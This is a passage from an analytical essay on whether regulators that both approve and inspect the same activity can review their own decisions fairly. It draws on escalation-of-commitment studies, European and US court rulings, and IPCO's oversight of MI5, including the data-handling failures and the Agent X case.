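Rotation can also make performance worse, as Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020) show in *Costs of Job Rotation*, using data on individual loans under a mandatory rotation rule. They point out that rotation disciplines staff only if managers can tell who was responsible for a problem. With hard information, which someone else can verify, a successor can prove that the previous officer missed something. With soft information, such as an impression of a borrower's character, each officer can blame the other, so neither has much reason to work hard on a case that both will handle.

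An inspectorate that wants to rotate its staff would therefore need records that a newcomer can check, such as test results and dated notes of what a company promised. If the approval rested mainly on an official's confidence in the company's managers, rotation would lose the official's knowledge of them and might not reveal any problems.

The trigger for a handover also matters. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on Commitment*, examined commercial lending decisions at an organisation that tried to reduce escalation through closer monitoring and changes of decision maker. Both measures reduced escalation, but they also gave some lenders a reason to hide bad loans. These lenders resisted downgrading borrowers' risk ratings and became more committed to those borrowers. Similarly, a regulator that moved a case to a new team whenever an inspector raised concerns would discourage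 inspectors from raising them. Rotation on fixed dates avoids this problem, because an inspector cannot delay it by writing a favourable report.

Some proposed remedies leave the same person in charge. Simonson and Staw (1992) tested several in an experiment and found three most effective: making a bad outcome less threatening, setting a minimum target in advance that would trigger a change of policy if missed, and judging people on how they decided instead of how things turned out. The last would appeal to regulators, because an official could admit that an approval had failed without admitting to careless work. But FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records that a two-experiment replication in 2021 failed to reproduce the effects of accountability, even with a stronger version of the treatment. It lists no replication of the other two remedies. Regulators could set a minimum target by specifying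 in the approval which results would lead to its suspension, but the support for this remedy comes from one experiment.

### Which effects the studies isolate

| Study | What differed between the groups | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Staw and the two replications | Who made the first investment | Commitment, mixed with preference |
| Bazerman and colleagues | Who promoted the employee | Commitment, mixed with preference |
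| Doerflinger and colleagues | Who made the first bet, with preference measured | Commitment, mostly separate from preference |
| Duflo and colleagues | Who chose and paid the auditor, and whether anyone re-checked | Payment and re-checks together |
| Hertzberg and colleagues | Whether the officer expected a successor | Fear of exposure |

None of these studies isolates the effect of familiarity. In the laboratory, participants have never met the people or companies they judge. In Gujarat, random assignment may have separated some auditors from factories they knew well, so part of the apparent effect of payment could be due to the loss of a friendly relationship. At the bank, officers were responsible for their borrowers and also knew them. Officers expecting a handover reported more bad news, even though they had usually known the borrower longer than officers who had just taken over. Fear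 of exposure seems to have outweighed any leniency that came from familiarity.

A cleaner test would follow inspectors who had no part in the original approval and compare their first visit to a site with their later ones, while a random set of sites received a new inspector each time. Until such a test is done, the case that rotation works by preventing familiarity is weaker than the case that it works through the threat of exposure. Policymakers considering rotation have often been concerned with familiarity. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of compulsory rotation of company auditors before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 was passed, though the Act did not adopt it.

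### Whether colleagues inherit a commitment

In a large agency, the person who inspects an activity is often not the person who approved it. Separation of functions relies on this, and it should work if only the person who made a decision is committed to it. In *Vicarious Entrapment*, Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009) tested whether a successor can take on someone else's commitment.

In the first experiment, 55 students read that another student had put $5 million into a division that then did badly. Half had to imagine that student's thoughts and feelings, and the rest had to stay objective. Those who took the other student's perspective gave the failing division more of the next $10 million, by 0.58 standard deviations. The second experiment, with 54 students, involved a manager who had hired an employee who performed poorly. Students who had first written about a day in the manager's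 life from his point of view gave the employee a larger pay rise and more holiday, by 0.59 standard deviations. In the third, 33 economics students wrote about working either with others or alone. Those who wrote about teamwork later invested more in a stranger's failing choice, by 0.96 standard deviations, and felt worse about themselves when they saw that it had failed.

The effects are large, but the samples are so small that the true effects could be far smaller, and two of the three results only just passed the usual test of statistical significance. None of the experiments included people reviewing their own decisions, so they do not show how much of the original decision-maker's commitment a successor takes on. But if the finding holds up, it affects where a regulator should draw its internal boundaries. Inspectors who train with the approvers, share an office with them and answer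 to the same director have many reasons to see things from the approvers' side. Gunia and colleagues recommend bringing in true outsiders.

There is less evidence from working organisations. Most support for giving the first decision and later responsibility to different people had come from laboratory studies of students. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested this advice in a working organisation in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* and found only conditional support for it.

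Credit rating agencies more closely resemble a regulator with two units, because they rate a security when it is issued and then monitor whether the rating still holds. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang (2011) on one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, securities built from bundles of debt. The agency's internal surveillance team judged more accurately than the team that handled the ratings business, and the difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. So a separate unit inside one organisation can see problems that the first unit missed or played down. But the ratings team also had clients to please, so its errors may have come more from the clients' payments than from commitment to its own earlier decisions.

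An agency's leaders may have their own reason to stand by a decision, whatever the inspectors think. *Staying the course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three experiments with 3,888 participants, far more than most studies in this area. Observers saw people who stuck with a course of action as more trustworthy, and entrusted them with 29% more money than people who did not. The participants were judging individuals, and the public may judge a safety regulator differently, especially after an accident. But if the public also sees a reversal as a sign of unreliability, the head of an agency could lose public trust because of a critical inspection report, even when the inspector who wrote it had no part in the approval.

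## Court rulings on bodies that combine functions

When someone challenges a body that combines functions, judges decide whether that person received a fair decision or whether the law protected people well enough. Fairness usually depends on whether there was actual or apparent bias.

Actual bias means that a decision-maker was prejudiced or had already made up their mind. It is hard to prove, because a biased decision-maker is unlikely to admit it and may not be aware of it. Courts therefore also consider apparent bias, where known facts justify doubts about a decision-maker's impartiality, whatever that person was thinking. The European Court of Human Rights explained both tests in *Kleyn and Others v. the Netherlands* (2003). A complainant who alleges apparent bias needs facts that objectively support the suspicion. In surveillance cases, the court also considers whether the system as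 a whole has enough safeguards, so strength in one part can make up for weakness in another.

### The American rule on investigators and deciders

The Administrative Procedure Act governs how US federal agencies make decisions. It bars an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case from helping to decide that case or a factually related one, except as a witness or counsel in public proceedings (5 U.S.C. 554(d)). In a case about deportation hearings, the US Supreme Court said that a fundamental purpose of the Act was to curb the practice of making one person both prosecutor and judge.

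The rule does not apply to applications for initial licences, to some proceedings about public utilities and carriers, or to the people who head the agency. Staff who examined an application for an initial licence may therefore advise on whether to grant it. Congress relaxed the rule for these applications perhaps because they involve no accusation.

The licence exception covers only the approval itself. The general rule does little to separate approval from later oversight, because it restricts people who have investigated or prosecuted, not people who have approved. It does not stop a commissioner who voted to grant a licence from later voting on whether to revoke it.

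The leading constitutional case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). Duane Larkin was a doctor who performed abortions in Milwaukee. Wisconsin's medical licensing board investigated whether he had practised under another name, split fees and let an unlicensed doctor work at his clinic. It then planned a hearing on whether to suspend his licence. A federal district court stopped the hearing because the board would be ruling on charges from its own investigation. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision.

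The Court began by presuming that officials are honest. To overcome this presumption, a challenger must show that combining the functions creates an unacceptable risk of bias under "a realistic appraisal of psychological tendencies and human weakness". The justices based this appraisal on precedent and legal practice rather than psychological research. They noted that a judge who issues an arrest warrant may later preside at the trial, and that agency heads often approve charges and then take part in the hearing.

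The Court also considered whether board members might become so "psychologically wedded" to their complaint that they would avoid appearing to have been wrong. This is close to the commitment that Staw and later researchers studied. The Court thought the risk tolerable because the board had found only probable cause, meaning enough evidence to proceed, so it would not be admitting a mistake if it later decided not to suspend Larkin's licence.

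That reasoning does not extend to a regulator reviewing its own approval, because a regulator that concludes it should never have granted a licence does admit a mistake. The Supreme Court drew the same distinction in a footnote, writing that reviewing one's own prior decisions "raises problems that are not present here". It cited earlier rulings that when the law requires a review of an initial decision, someone other than the original decision-maker must do it.

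According to *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings*, *Withrow* is the main reason American lawyers have long accepted agencies that investigate, charge and judge. The article argues that *Williams v. Pennsylvania*, a 2016 ruling on the disqualification of a judge, raises a substantial question about one aspect of this arrangement.

The Court also distinguished Larkin's case from *In re Murchison* (1955), in which a state judge had questioned witnesses in secret, charged two of them with contempt and then convicted them himself. The Supreme Court objected partly because he had probably relied on his own impressions of the secret session, which the defence could not test by cross-examination. This kind of inside knowledge, which defenders of dual-role regulators see as an advantage, can make a hearing unfair because nobody can properly answer evidence that exists only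 in the decision-maker's memory.

*Withrow* is also a limited guide to dual-role regulators because it concerned harshness. Larkin feared that the board would be too harsh on him, whereas the main worry about such regulators is that they will be too lenient towards what they approved. A company has no reason to sue a regulator for defending the company's licence. The people harmed by leniency, such as patients or depositors, may not know about it or may have no right to sue. Courts therefore hear more cases about unfair punishment than about faults that a regulator overlooked.

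### Judges who had advised on the measure

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives people the right to have an independent and impartial tribunal decide disputes over their civil rights and criminal charges against them. The European Court of Human Rights applied Article 6 to self-review in *Procola v. Luxembourg* (1995).

Procola, a dairy association, objected to its milk quotas. Luxembourg's Conseil d'État both advised the government on draft laws and served as the country's administrative court. After the Conseil struck down the original quotas in 1987, the government drafted new ones and asked for its advice. The Conseil replied that the new quotas could apply to earlier years only if parliament passed a law, and it drafted the bill. Procola challenged the backdated quotas in the Conseil's judicial committee and lost before five judges, four of whom had helped to prepare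 the advice and the bill.

The government argued that the judges had no choice because they could not overturn an act of parliament. The European Court unanimously found a breach. It held that Procola had legitimate grounds to fear that the judges felt bound by their earlier advice, and that this doubt was enough, "however slight its justification". The Court did not find that any judge was biased. It also refused to order repayment of the roughly five million Luxembourg francs that Procola claimed, because it saw no causal link between the breach and Procola's defeat.

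In *Kleyn*, the Court narrowed the effect of this ruling. Residents and businesses objected to the route of the Betuweroute, a freight railway from Rotterdam towards the German border. The Dutch Council of State had advised on the bill that set the procedure for planning such projects, and later heard the appeals against the route. All three judges belonged to the Council's advisory section, although two had joined after it advised on this bill.

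The Court held by twelve votes to five that there was no breach, because the advice and the appeals did not involve "the same case" or "the same decision". The Council had suggested that the bill name the places where the railway would start and end, but it had expressed no view on the exact route between them. Judge Ress, who agreed with the result, proposed judging whether two decisions are the same by comparing their facts and legal questions, and perhaps also the parties.

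Judge Thomassen, in a dissent joined by one colleague, thought this too narrow. The Council had advised on a law that would apply directly to a controversial railway, and appellants did not know in advance which judges would hear their case or what part those judges had played in the advice. The majority was also not confident that the Council's arrangements would secure an impartial tribunal in every case. After *Procola*, the Council had begun replacing judges who had advised on the matter under appeal, but it checked only when a party raised the issue.

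France intervened to defend combining advisory and judicial roles, since its own Conseil d'État does both. It argued that advisers who also sit as judges are better at spotting illegal measures before they take effect. But France still required a judge to withdraw from a case if they had been the reporting judge when the Conseil advised on the same decision. An organisation can therefore keep both functions while excluding individuals from files on which they have already advised.

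By analogy with *Kleyn*, a regulator could write general safety standards and later judge whether a company had met them. Its impartiality would be easier to challenge if the same officials approved a specific product and then ruled on whether that approval was justified. But Article 6 applies only when a body determines someone's rights or a criminal charge. An inspector who visits a site and writes a report usually does neither, so officials could inspect what they had approved without breaching Article 6.

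### A banking commission that investigated and punished

A regulator can come within Article 6 when it imposes penalties. France's Banking Commission supervised Dubus, an investment firm in Lille. It sent the same inspector to the firm in 1997 and 2000, according to the French text of the judgment, *Dubus S.A. c. France* (2009). The commission opened disciplinary proceedings based on the second report. Its secretariat, which was responsible for inspections, then wrote the reply to the firm's defence. The commission issued a formal reprimand in October 2001.

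The firm appealed to the French Conseil d'État and lost in 2003. The Conseil held that the Convention did not require investigating and judging to be separate. It considered the proceedings impartial because the inspectors and the secretariat took no part in deciding the penalty.

The European Court of Human Rights disagreed unanimously in *Dubus S.A. v. France* (2009). It accepted that a body can combine investigation and judgment and still be impartial, but found that neither the rules nor the commission's conduct had clearly separated prosecuting, investigating and judging. The firm could reasonably have thought that the same people had prosecuted and tried it, even though the inspectors took no part in the final decision.

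France changed the structure in 2010, as the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/ResDH(2011)102* (2011) records. It created a Prudential Supervisory Authority with a 16-member College, which decides whether to open proceedings, and a five-member Sanctions Committee, which alone imposes penalties. Nobody may sit on both. The reform also merged the bodies that licensed and supervised banks and insurers into the new authority, which put approval and later oversight under one regulator. The Council of Europe accepted that France had complied with the judgment. A state can therefore satisfy the Court on impartiality in disciplinary cases and still have a regulator that both approves and oversees the same activity.

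### Sweden's Foreign Intelligence Inspectorate

The European Court of Human Rights' *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021) is the ruling that deals most directly with an oversight body reviewing its own work. Centrum för rättvisa, a Swedish foundation that represents people in human rights cases, complained that Sweden's signals intelligence agency, the FRA, might be intercepting its communications. Voorhoof (2021) explains in *European Court of Human Rights (Grand Chamber): Centrum för Rättvisa v. Sweden* that the foundation did not have to prove that this had happened. The judges could therefore examine the law in the abstract, which overcame a common obstacle to challenging the oversight of secret activities.

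The FRA intercepts communications in bulk as they cross the Swedish border and uses search terms called selectors to pick out what it wants. Sweden had already separated approval from later oversight. A special court, the Foreign Intelligence Court, granted permits for interception, and the Foreign Intelligence Inspectorate supervised how the FRA used the permits.

But the Inspectorate also took part in operations. Telecommunications companies had to deliver cross-border signals to agreed collection points, and the Inspectorate then gave the FRA access to the channels its permit covered. It also inspected the FRA's selectors, reports and destruction of data, and it could order the FRA to stop an operation or destroy what it had collected. Anyone could ask the Inspectorate to check whether the FRA had intercepted their communications and, if so, whether it had acted lawfully.

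Suppose the Inspectorate had mistakenly given the FRA access to a channel outside its permit. Someone whose emails passed through that channel could complain, but the Inspectorate would be investigating its own mistake. The complainant would learn only that an investigation had taken place, and could not appeal.

Between 2009 and 2017 the Inspectorate carried out 102 inspections. These led to 15 opinions addressed to the FRA and one to the government, but the Inspectorate never found reason to stop an operation or have data destroyed. It handled 132 requests from individuals between 2010 and 2017 and found nothing unlawful in any of them.

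A seven-judge chamber of the court had unanimously found no violation in 2018. The Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 judges that reconsiders important cases, found a violation, though it did not regard the Inspectorate as weak or captured. Current or former judges led the Inspectorate's board, the other members came from candidates proposed by the parties in parliament, and it had access to all the FRA's relevant documents. The Court concluded that the Inspectorate's supervision was effective.

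The Grand Chamber's objection concerned the handling of complaints. The Inspectorate's supervisory work included taking or authorising operational decisions, so it might have to assess its own activities when someone complained. It worked in secret and had no duty to give the complainant reasons. The Court wrote that in those conditions the dual role might create a "temptation to overlook an omission or misconduct" in order to avoid criticism. It did not point to any complaint in which the Inspectorate had done this.

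They then looked for safeguards that might make up for this. Sweden's National Audit Office had audited the Inspectorate and reported in 2015 that the FRA took the Inspectorate's suggestions seriously, but it criticised the poor documentation of inspections. The government had not shown that these audits covered individual complaints, and the auditors had no legal duty to examine them. A general performance audit could easily miss the cases in which the Inspectorate had reviewed its own actions.

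The parliamentary ombudsmen and the Chancellor of Justice, who oversee public authorities, could also investigate complaints. People seemed to have made little use of them for bulk interception, and neither could provide the legal procedure the Court considered essential, one held before an independent body, as adversarial as possible, and ending in a reasoned and binding decision.

The Court accepted that surveillance requires secrecy but said Sweden could still have given reasons to a security-cleared lawyer acting in the complainant's interests. Published reasons would also have shown how the Inspectorate interpreted the law. The judges cited Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, as evidence that a state can combine security with reliable review.

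The judges treated the dual role and the lack of reasoned decisions as a single shortcoming. They knew little about how the Foreign Intelligence Court approved selectors aimed at individuals, or how the FRA applied the rules on destroying data. This made a reliable complaints procedure more important, so they gave the shortcoming more weight.

The Court found two other shortcomings. Sweden had no clear rule on destroying intercepted material that contained no personal data, and the FRA did not have to consider people's privacy before it shared intelligence with foreign partners. The judges weighed all three shortcomings against the system's strengths and found, by fifteen votes to two, that Sweden had violated the right to respect for private life under Article 8 of the Convention.

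The judgment against Sweden therefore does not make a dual role unlawful by itself. In *Procola*, a slight doubt about the judges' impartiality was enough to find a violation, because Article 6 required an impartial tribunal. In the Swedish case, the Court weighed the whole system under Article 8, and the outcome might have been different if Sweden had given complainants reasons or closed the gap in its rules on sharing intelligence. The Court did not say which changes would have been enough.

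### The separate opinion that went further

Judge Pinto de Albuquerque voted with the majority but thought its reasoning far too mild. He wrote that the Inspectorate was a judge in its own cause, and that this was the "simple reason" it had never sided with a complainant. He also disputed its independence, since the government appointed its members for renewable terms. He thought the Foreign Intelligence Court was no better, and could not understand why the majority criticised the Inspectorate's secrecy but accepted a court that had never held a public hearing.

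The 132 unsuccessful complaints are weaker evidence than he suggested. People could complain without any sign that the FRA had intercepted their messages, so most complaints may have been unfounded. If one complaint in a hundred was justified, a perfectly honest and competent reviewer would have about a 27% chance of finding nothing unlawful in 132 cases.

Even the judge who objected most strongly to self-review proposed a single court of senior judges that would both authorise interception and regularly supervise it. He was prepared to combine the two roles if those performing them were independent judges with real powers. He did not explain how this court would handle a complaint about its own authorisation.

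Three other judges in the majority wanted stricter safeguards generally. The two dissenters, Judges Kjølbro and Wennerström, rejected the majority's reasoning on complaints and on sharing intelligence, but chose not to set out their arguments.

### Sweden's response

According to the Council of Europe's *Sweden* (2025), a 2024 reform of Swedish law added a clear rule on destroying material that contains no personal data and a duty to consider privacy before sharing intelligence abroad. It also created "an effective system of ex post facto independent review", meaning review after the event. The Committee of Ministers, which checks that states carry out the Court's judgments, considered these changes sufficient and ended its supervision of the case at its meeting of 10–12 June 2025.

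The Council of Europe's announcement does not name the body that now hears complaints, so it leaves open whether Sweden moved them to a separate organisation or to a separate unit within the Inspectorate, two quite different forms of separation. The committee approved the law as written and said it expected Sweden to apply it properly. It reported no results from complaints decided under the new system.

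### A legal minimum

These rulings set a minimum standard of independence for certain decisions. In Europe, a judge should not rule on a measure they helped to prepare, and a regulator that imposes penalties must clearly separate accusing from judging. A surveillance watchdog that handles complaints about its own work in secret, without giving reasons, is vulnerable to challenge. American constitutional law is less strict when an agency investigates and then judges, but *Withrow* treats reviewing one's own decisions as a different problem.

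None of the courts tested whether separation helps a regulator find more faults. Compliance with a ruling does not show this either, since a fully independent complaints body could still lack the technical knowledge to recognise an unlawful search. Sweden's reform could provide some evidence if the new reviewers published how many complaints they upheld, or re-examined a sample of the 132 old files where the records survive. Finding unlawful interception that the Inspectorate had missed would show that the earlier reviews had failed, though the cause might be either poor technique or reluctance to admit a mistake.

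## The working record of surveillance oversight bodies

IPCO has approved and inspected the same kinds of surveillance since 2017, so Britain has some practical evidence of how a dual-role body works. Much of that evidence comes from IPCO's own annual reports and public statements. The two best-documented cases concern MI5, the domestic security service. They show more about IPCO's dependence on what MI5 told it than about its willingness to criticise its own approvals.

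### From application to inspection

For the most intrusive powers, a minister decides on the warrant and a Judicial Commissioner then reviews that decision. According to IPCO, the warrant must be necessary for national security, for the country's economic wellbeing, or to prevent or detect serious crime. A commissioner who finds the application unclear can ask for more information before deciding.

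Inspectors, who come later, also start from what the agency gives them. Before an inspection of MI5's use of agents (people who secretly inform for it), MI5 supplies a complete list of those it authorised during the period and may point out problems, according to a statement by IPCO (2025) on one such case. The inspectors then choose which cases to examine. They send MI5 a draft report so it can correct factual mistakes, and the Commissioner sends the final version to the head of MI5. Agents are an exception to the usual sequence because MI5 can authorise them itself and IPCO checks afterwards.

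Requests for communications data used to go to a separate Office for Communications Data Authorisations, which answered to the same Commissioner. It merged with IPCO in March 2024. The two had been combining their back-office work since 2020 to save money and effort, and they now have one chief executive. IPCO reports harmonising their policies and holding staff workshops to agree on a common mission. This may well make the office run better. But if Gunia and colleagues are right that people can take on the commitments of colleagues they identify with, a shared culture also makes it a little harder for inspectors to fault an approval.

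### The dispute of 2016

Parliament debated this arrangement before it passed the Investigatory Powers Act, but it conflated two proposals. One was to create a statutory commission instead of giving the powers to a judge with supporting staff, and the other was to separate approval from inspection. David Anderson, the reviewer of terrorism legislation, wanted a commission but was content for it to do both.

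The Interception of Communications Commissioner's Office, which inspected interception but did not approve it, told the UK Parliament's joint committee that Judicial Commissioners would carry out only "a very narrow part of the oversight", because inspectors and other staff would do most of it. The office argued that inspectors therefore needed their own legal power to demand information and open investigations. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, agreed that the draft bill did not make clear whether the new Commissioner could start an inquiry without being asked. The committee recommended creating a commission and could not see why the Home Office had not proposed one.

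Hansard's *Investigatory Powers Bill (Thirteenth sitting) Debate* (2016) records that in April 2016 Keir Starmer, then speaking for the Labour opposition, accepted that following a warrant from beginning to end had advantages. He said it would be a good thing if the overseers were reviewing someone else's work, but objected that the same team would take the steps and then oversee them. Joanna Cherry, of the Scottish National Party, asked whether the public would have confidence in commissioners who checked their own homework.

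Robert Buckland, the Solicitor General, answered that a commission would cost at least £500,000 more for the same number of commissioners and inspectors, because of spending on things such as human resources, IT and procurement. He also argued that a single body could scrutinise a warrant throughout its life. Lord Judge, whose Office of Surveillance Commissioners already had both approval and inspection roles, had "strongly recommended" that inspectors report back to those who gave the authorisation. Buckland also quoted Anderson, who saw "considerable benefit in dialogue". Commissioners could tell inspectors what to look for. If an agency was not carrying out a warrant properly, inspectors could suggest sending the warrant back to the commissioners, who might change or cancel it.

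The £500,000 was the estimated cost of a commission, and is about 3% of IPCO's budget for 2025/26. Anderson's plan shows that a commission could still have done both jobs, so the estimate is a poor guide to the cost of two separate bodies, which would have needed two sets of managers and some way of sharing secret files.

Anderson and Lord Judge had a good practical point, but their examples concern how an agency uses a warrant. A commissioner loses nothing by cancelling a warrant that MI5 has abused. Starmer was concerned about an inspector who thinks the commissioner should have refused the warrant, which neither example covers. Dialogue also does not require a single employer. Parliament could have created two bodies and required each to pass on what it learned, as the Basel standard does for banking authorities.

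The oversight offices' experience did not settle the matter either, since both recommended something close to their own way of working. Parliament passed the Act without the commission. In a later review published by the UK government, Anderson wrote that the Act had improved authorisation and oversight, notably by requiring independent commissioners to approve certain warrants. He was comparing the Act with the system before 2016, under which ministers issued interception warrants without a judge's approval, rather than comparing a combined body with a divided one.

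### MI5's data-handling failures

The failures that MI5 disclosed in early 2019 are a serious test of IPCO's claim that its dual role gives it extra insight.

MI5 staff knew that the agency was storing data in systems that did not properly control how long it was kept or when it was deleted. Privacy International (2022), a campaign group that took MI5 to court over the failures, quotes a January 2016 MI5 legal paper that called parts of the agency's systems "ungoverned spaces". Another internal document, from February 2017, compared them to the "wild west".

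Adrian Fulford, then the Commissioner, heard about the problem from MI5 at a briefing on 27 February 2019. IPCO's *IPCs decision 5 April 2019* (2019) says the account was too complicated to note in full. A written version arrived on 11 March. Fulford immediately ordered an inspection, and inspectors were at work on 18 March. They reported on 29 March, and he issued his decision a week later. Because MI5 mentioned in its letter that it had identified risks as early as January 2016, he also asked the inspectors to find out how much MI5 had known.

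IPCO investigated quickly once it knew of the problem, but it learned of it from MI5, about three years after MI5's own lawyers had described it. The flow of information that Anderson and Lord Judge hoped for depends on inspectors finding things out. In this case, neither the approvers nor the inspectors had anything to tell the other about these systems, however often they might have talked.

The failures also affected IPCO's approvals. The Act requires safeguards for data that an agency obtains under a warrant, including limits on keeping it. A Judicial Commissioner deciding on a warrant sees the agency's application but does not inspect its systems, and so has to assume that the agency will handle the material as the law requires. That assumption was unsafe for the systems concerned, so any commissioner who had approved a warrant that fed data into them had done so on a mistaken basis.

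This self-review was fairly comfortable. Fulford could accept that approvals had rested on a false picture without conceding that any commissioner had judged poorly, because MI5 had held the relevant facts. A regulator that revokes a licence because the applicant lied is in a similar position. It would have been more awkward to ask whether the commissioners should have questioned MI5 about storage before approving so many warrants. A reviewer from outside IPCO would have had less reason to avoid that question.

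The best argument for the dual role in this case is that it gave the overseer leverage over MI5. MI5 needs a steady supply of new warrants, and the person who had just read the inspection report was also in charge of the judges who approve them. An inspectorate without that power can only recommend changes and publicise failures. MI5 responded to the March inspection with a major programme of repairs, according to the UK government's *CIR independent verification report*. A wider Compliance Improvement Programme followed in July 2019, with a first phase due to finish by June 2020 and a second running to the end of that year. IPCO's inspectors returned to check progress.

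It is hard to say how much of this was due to leverage, because MI5 also had to answer to ministers and, before long, a court. Privacy International's *MI5 ungoverned spaces challenge* lists a letter from MI5's head to the Home Secretary in April 2019, a second inspection report, and several exchanges with the Commissioner that spring. The threat to refuse warrants is also hard to carry out in full, because the country would lose intelligence about terrorism. The US drug regulator had the same difficulty with suspending useful drugs. A commissioner has more flexibility, though, because he can refuse warrants one at a time.

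In another case, the Commissioner's power over future approvals did not bring quick cooperation. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary, who issues warrants for the foreign intelligence agencies, denied the Commissioner access to certain documents. IPCO says this was the first such refusal by any public authority. The Commissioner challenged the refusal and got the documents in September 2024.

A separate inspectorate could use the same leverage if it had a reliable way to send its findings to the approving judges and the judges were willing to act on another body's report. Combining the functions makes both conditions more likely, though it doesn't guarantee either.

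### Agent X and the finding that IPCO removed

The second case concerned a right-wing extremist and MI5 agent known in court as X. A BBC investigation found that he had abused two former partners and had tried to terrorise one of them, known as Beth, by telling her he worked for MI5. In 2022 the Attorney General went to court to stop the BBC from naming him. A senior MI5 officer gave evidence that MI5 had kept to its usual policy of neither confirming nor denying whether someone is an agent. In fact, an MI5 media officer had confirmed to a BBC journalist that X was an agent, according to The Straits Times' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026).

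The false evidence affected how the courts handled the case. According to the High Court judgment published by The National Archives, the judge had worded each public ruling to avoid revealing whether X was an agent. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *BETH v Security Service* (2025) records that the Attorney General later accepted that the evidence was false.

IPCO's inspectors did not look at X's case until MI5 wrote to them in January 2022 about the BBC's interest. They carried out a detailed inspection that August and found that MI5 had fallen short in its duties towards the welfare of X and the people his work affected, and that its records were seriously inadequate. They also concluded, correctly, that MI5 had disclosed X's status to the BBC.

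MI5 saw a draft of IPCO's report in February 2023 and firmly denied the disclosure. IPCO asked for records from the time, first at a meeting in April and then in a letter that December from Brian Leveson, who had succeeded Fulford. MI5 had none, but it repeated its assurances and sent copies of evidence prepared for the High Court. IPCO then removed the finding and issued the final version in March 2024.

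IPCO had asked MI5 to support its denial, and then in effect accepted the same denial in the form of court evidence. IPCO defends the decision by arguing that the disclosure was not material to its own work. MI5 should have kept a clear record of such an important matter whether or not the disclosure had happened, and the final report criticised it more strongly for failing to do so. That is a fair account of an inspector's task, but the disclosure was highly material to the High Court and to Beth, who was suing MI5 in a tribunal. If the finding had stayed in the report and reached the judges, they might have had reason to question MI5's evidence much sooner.

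Some of the mistakes in the report seem to have been IPCO's own. Daniel De Simone, the BBC journalist concerned, identifies three false statements in the final version. His article *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case* reports that IPCO attributed two of them to MI5's assurances. The third was that De Simone's own witness statement "confirms that no disclosure of X's status" took place. The witness statement did not confirm this, as anyone reading it could have seen, and IPCO later said only that it did not assert a disclosure.

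This case is weaker evidence against the dual role than it first appears, because no Judicial Commissioner had approved the use of X, so IPCO had no earlier approval to defend. A separate inspectorate that sent drafts to MI5 and trusted its assurances could have made the same mistake. The failure looks more like the "case hardening" that Murray and colleagues describe, or too much respect for evidence given in court.

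The dual role could have contributed. An office that approves MI5's warrants every week relies on MI5 to describe its operations truthfully. If it concludes that MI5 has given a false account of one matter, it has to question the applications it has already approved. An inspectorate with no part in approvals would find that conclusion less disruptive. This difference could plausibly make a dual-role body slow to disbelieve an agency, but nothing in the published chronology shows that it influenced IPCO.

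### The investigation that followed

Two official inquiries, one of them commissioned by the Home Secretary, cleared MI5 and its officers of deliberate wrongdoing. In July 2025 the High Court refused to rely on their conclusions. According to the BBC's *Judges order 'robust' inquiry into MI5 false evidence*, the judges found "serious procedural deficiencies" in MI5's investigations and recommended a new one under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. Starmer, by then Prime Minister, ordered it that September. According to the timeline in IPCO's *Agent X Investigation*, he used a section of the 2016 Act that lets the Prime Minister direct the Commissioner to investigate. Leveson's deputy, John Goldring, led the work.

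Choosing IPCO made sense because its staff had security clearance, knew how MI5 ran agents and could demand secret files. IPCO's *Agent X Progress update* (2025) reports that the team sought and reviewed a great many documents that the High Court and the tribunal had not received. A newly formed inquiry might have taken months to do the same.

IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) summarises severe criticism of MI5. The person who disclosed X's status knew throughout what he had done and failed to report it. Others in MI5 also knew, but a false account came to be accepted. The file on X contained evidence that should have led MI5 to inquire further. When IPCO asked a second time whether the policy had been maintained, MI5 should "certainly" have checked more carefully before answering.

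IPCO had itself dropped a correct finding, and Leveson had handled the correspondence. His own deputy then investigated, and Leveson published the result. The summary criticises MI5 for misleading IPCO, but not IPCO for accepting an assurance that came without records. That omission may be justified, since the High Court, an outside body, had already found that MI5 misled IPCO, and the investigation was mainly about the evidence given to the courts. Even so, a judge or former inspector with no connection to IPCO could have determined more convincingly whether it should have kept the finding.

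The consequences have come mostly from elsewhere. On the day of publication, the government said it planned to tighten oversight of MI5 (ABC News, *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts*, 2026). In November 2026 the High Court decided against contempt proceedings because it thought they would not be in the public interest, but said the police could still send evidence of other offences to prosecutors. MI5's head apologised again and has begun a programme of changes, which IPCO will inspect.

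In both MI5 cases, staff inside MI5 knew the truth long before the Commissioner accepted it, and IPCO's formal powers did not uncover it. In 2019, MI5 eventually volunteered the information. In the case of Agent X, the truth emerged because a journalist who had been present at the conversations was able to contradict MI5's account. Such outside evidence is rare in surveillance.

### What refusals and errors can show

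IPCO authorises the great majority of agencies' requests. Public authorities received just under 360,000 authorisations across all powers in 2023, and Judicial Commissioners refused few applications, according to IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025). In 2025, authorities submitted 349,097 applications for communications data and IPCO authorised 316,961, according to figures from IPCO's latest annual report cited in EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026). The difference of about 9% is not a refusal rate, because some of those applications may have been returned for more detail, withdrawn or still undecided at the end of the year.

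Even an exact refusal rate would show little about the quality of the decisions. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 applications and refuse 10, a rate of 1%. The first received only 10 unjustified applications and refused them all. The second received 100 and approved 90 of them. A third office, stricter than both, might send 50 weak applications back for rewriting and refuse none. Agencies also learn what an approver will accept and stop asking for the rest, so a strict office may see its refusals fall over time.

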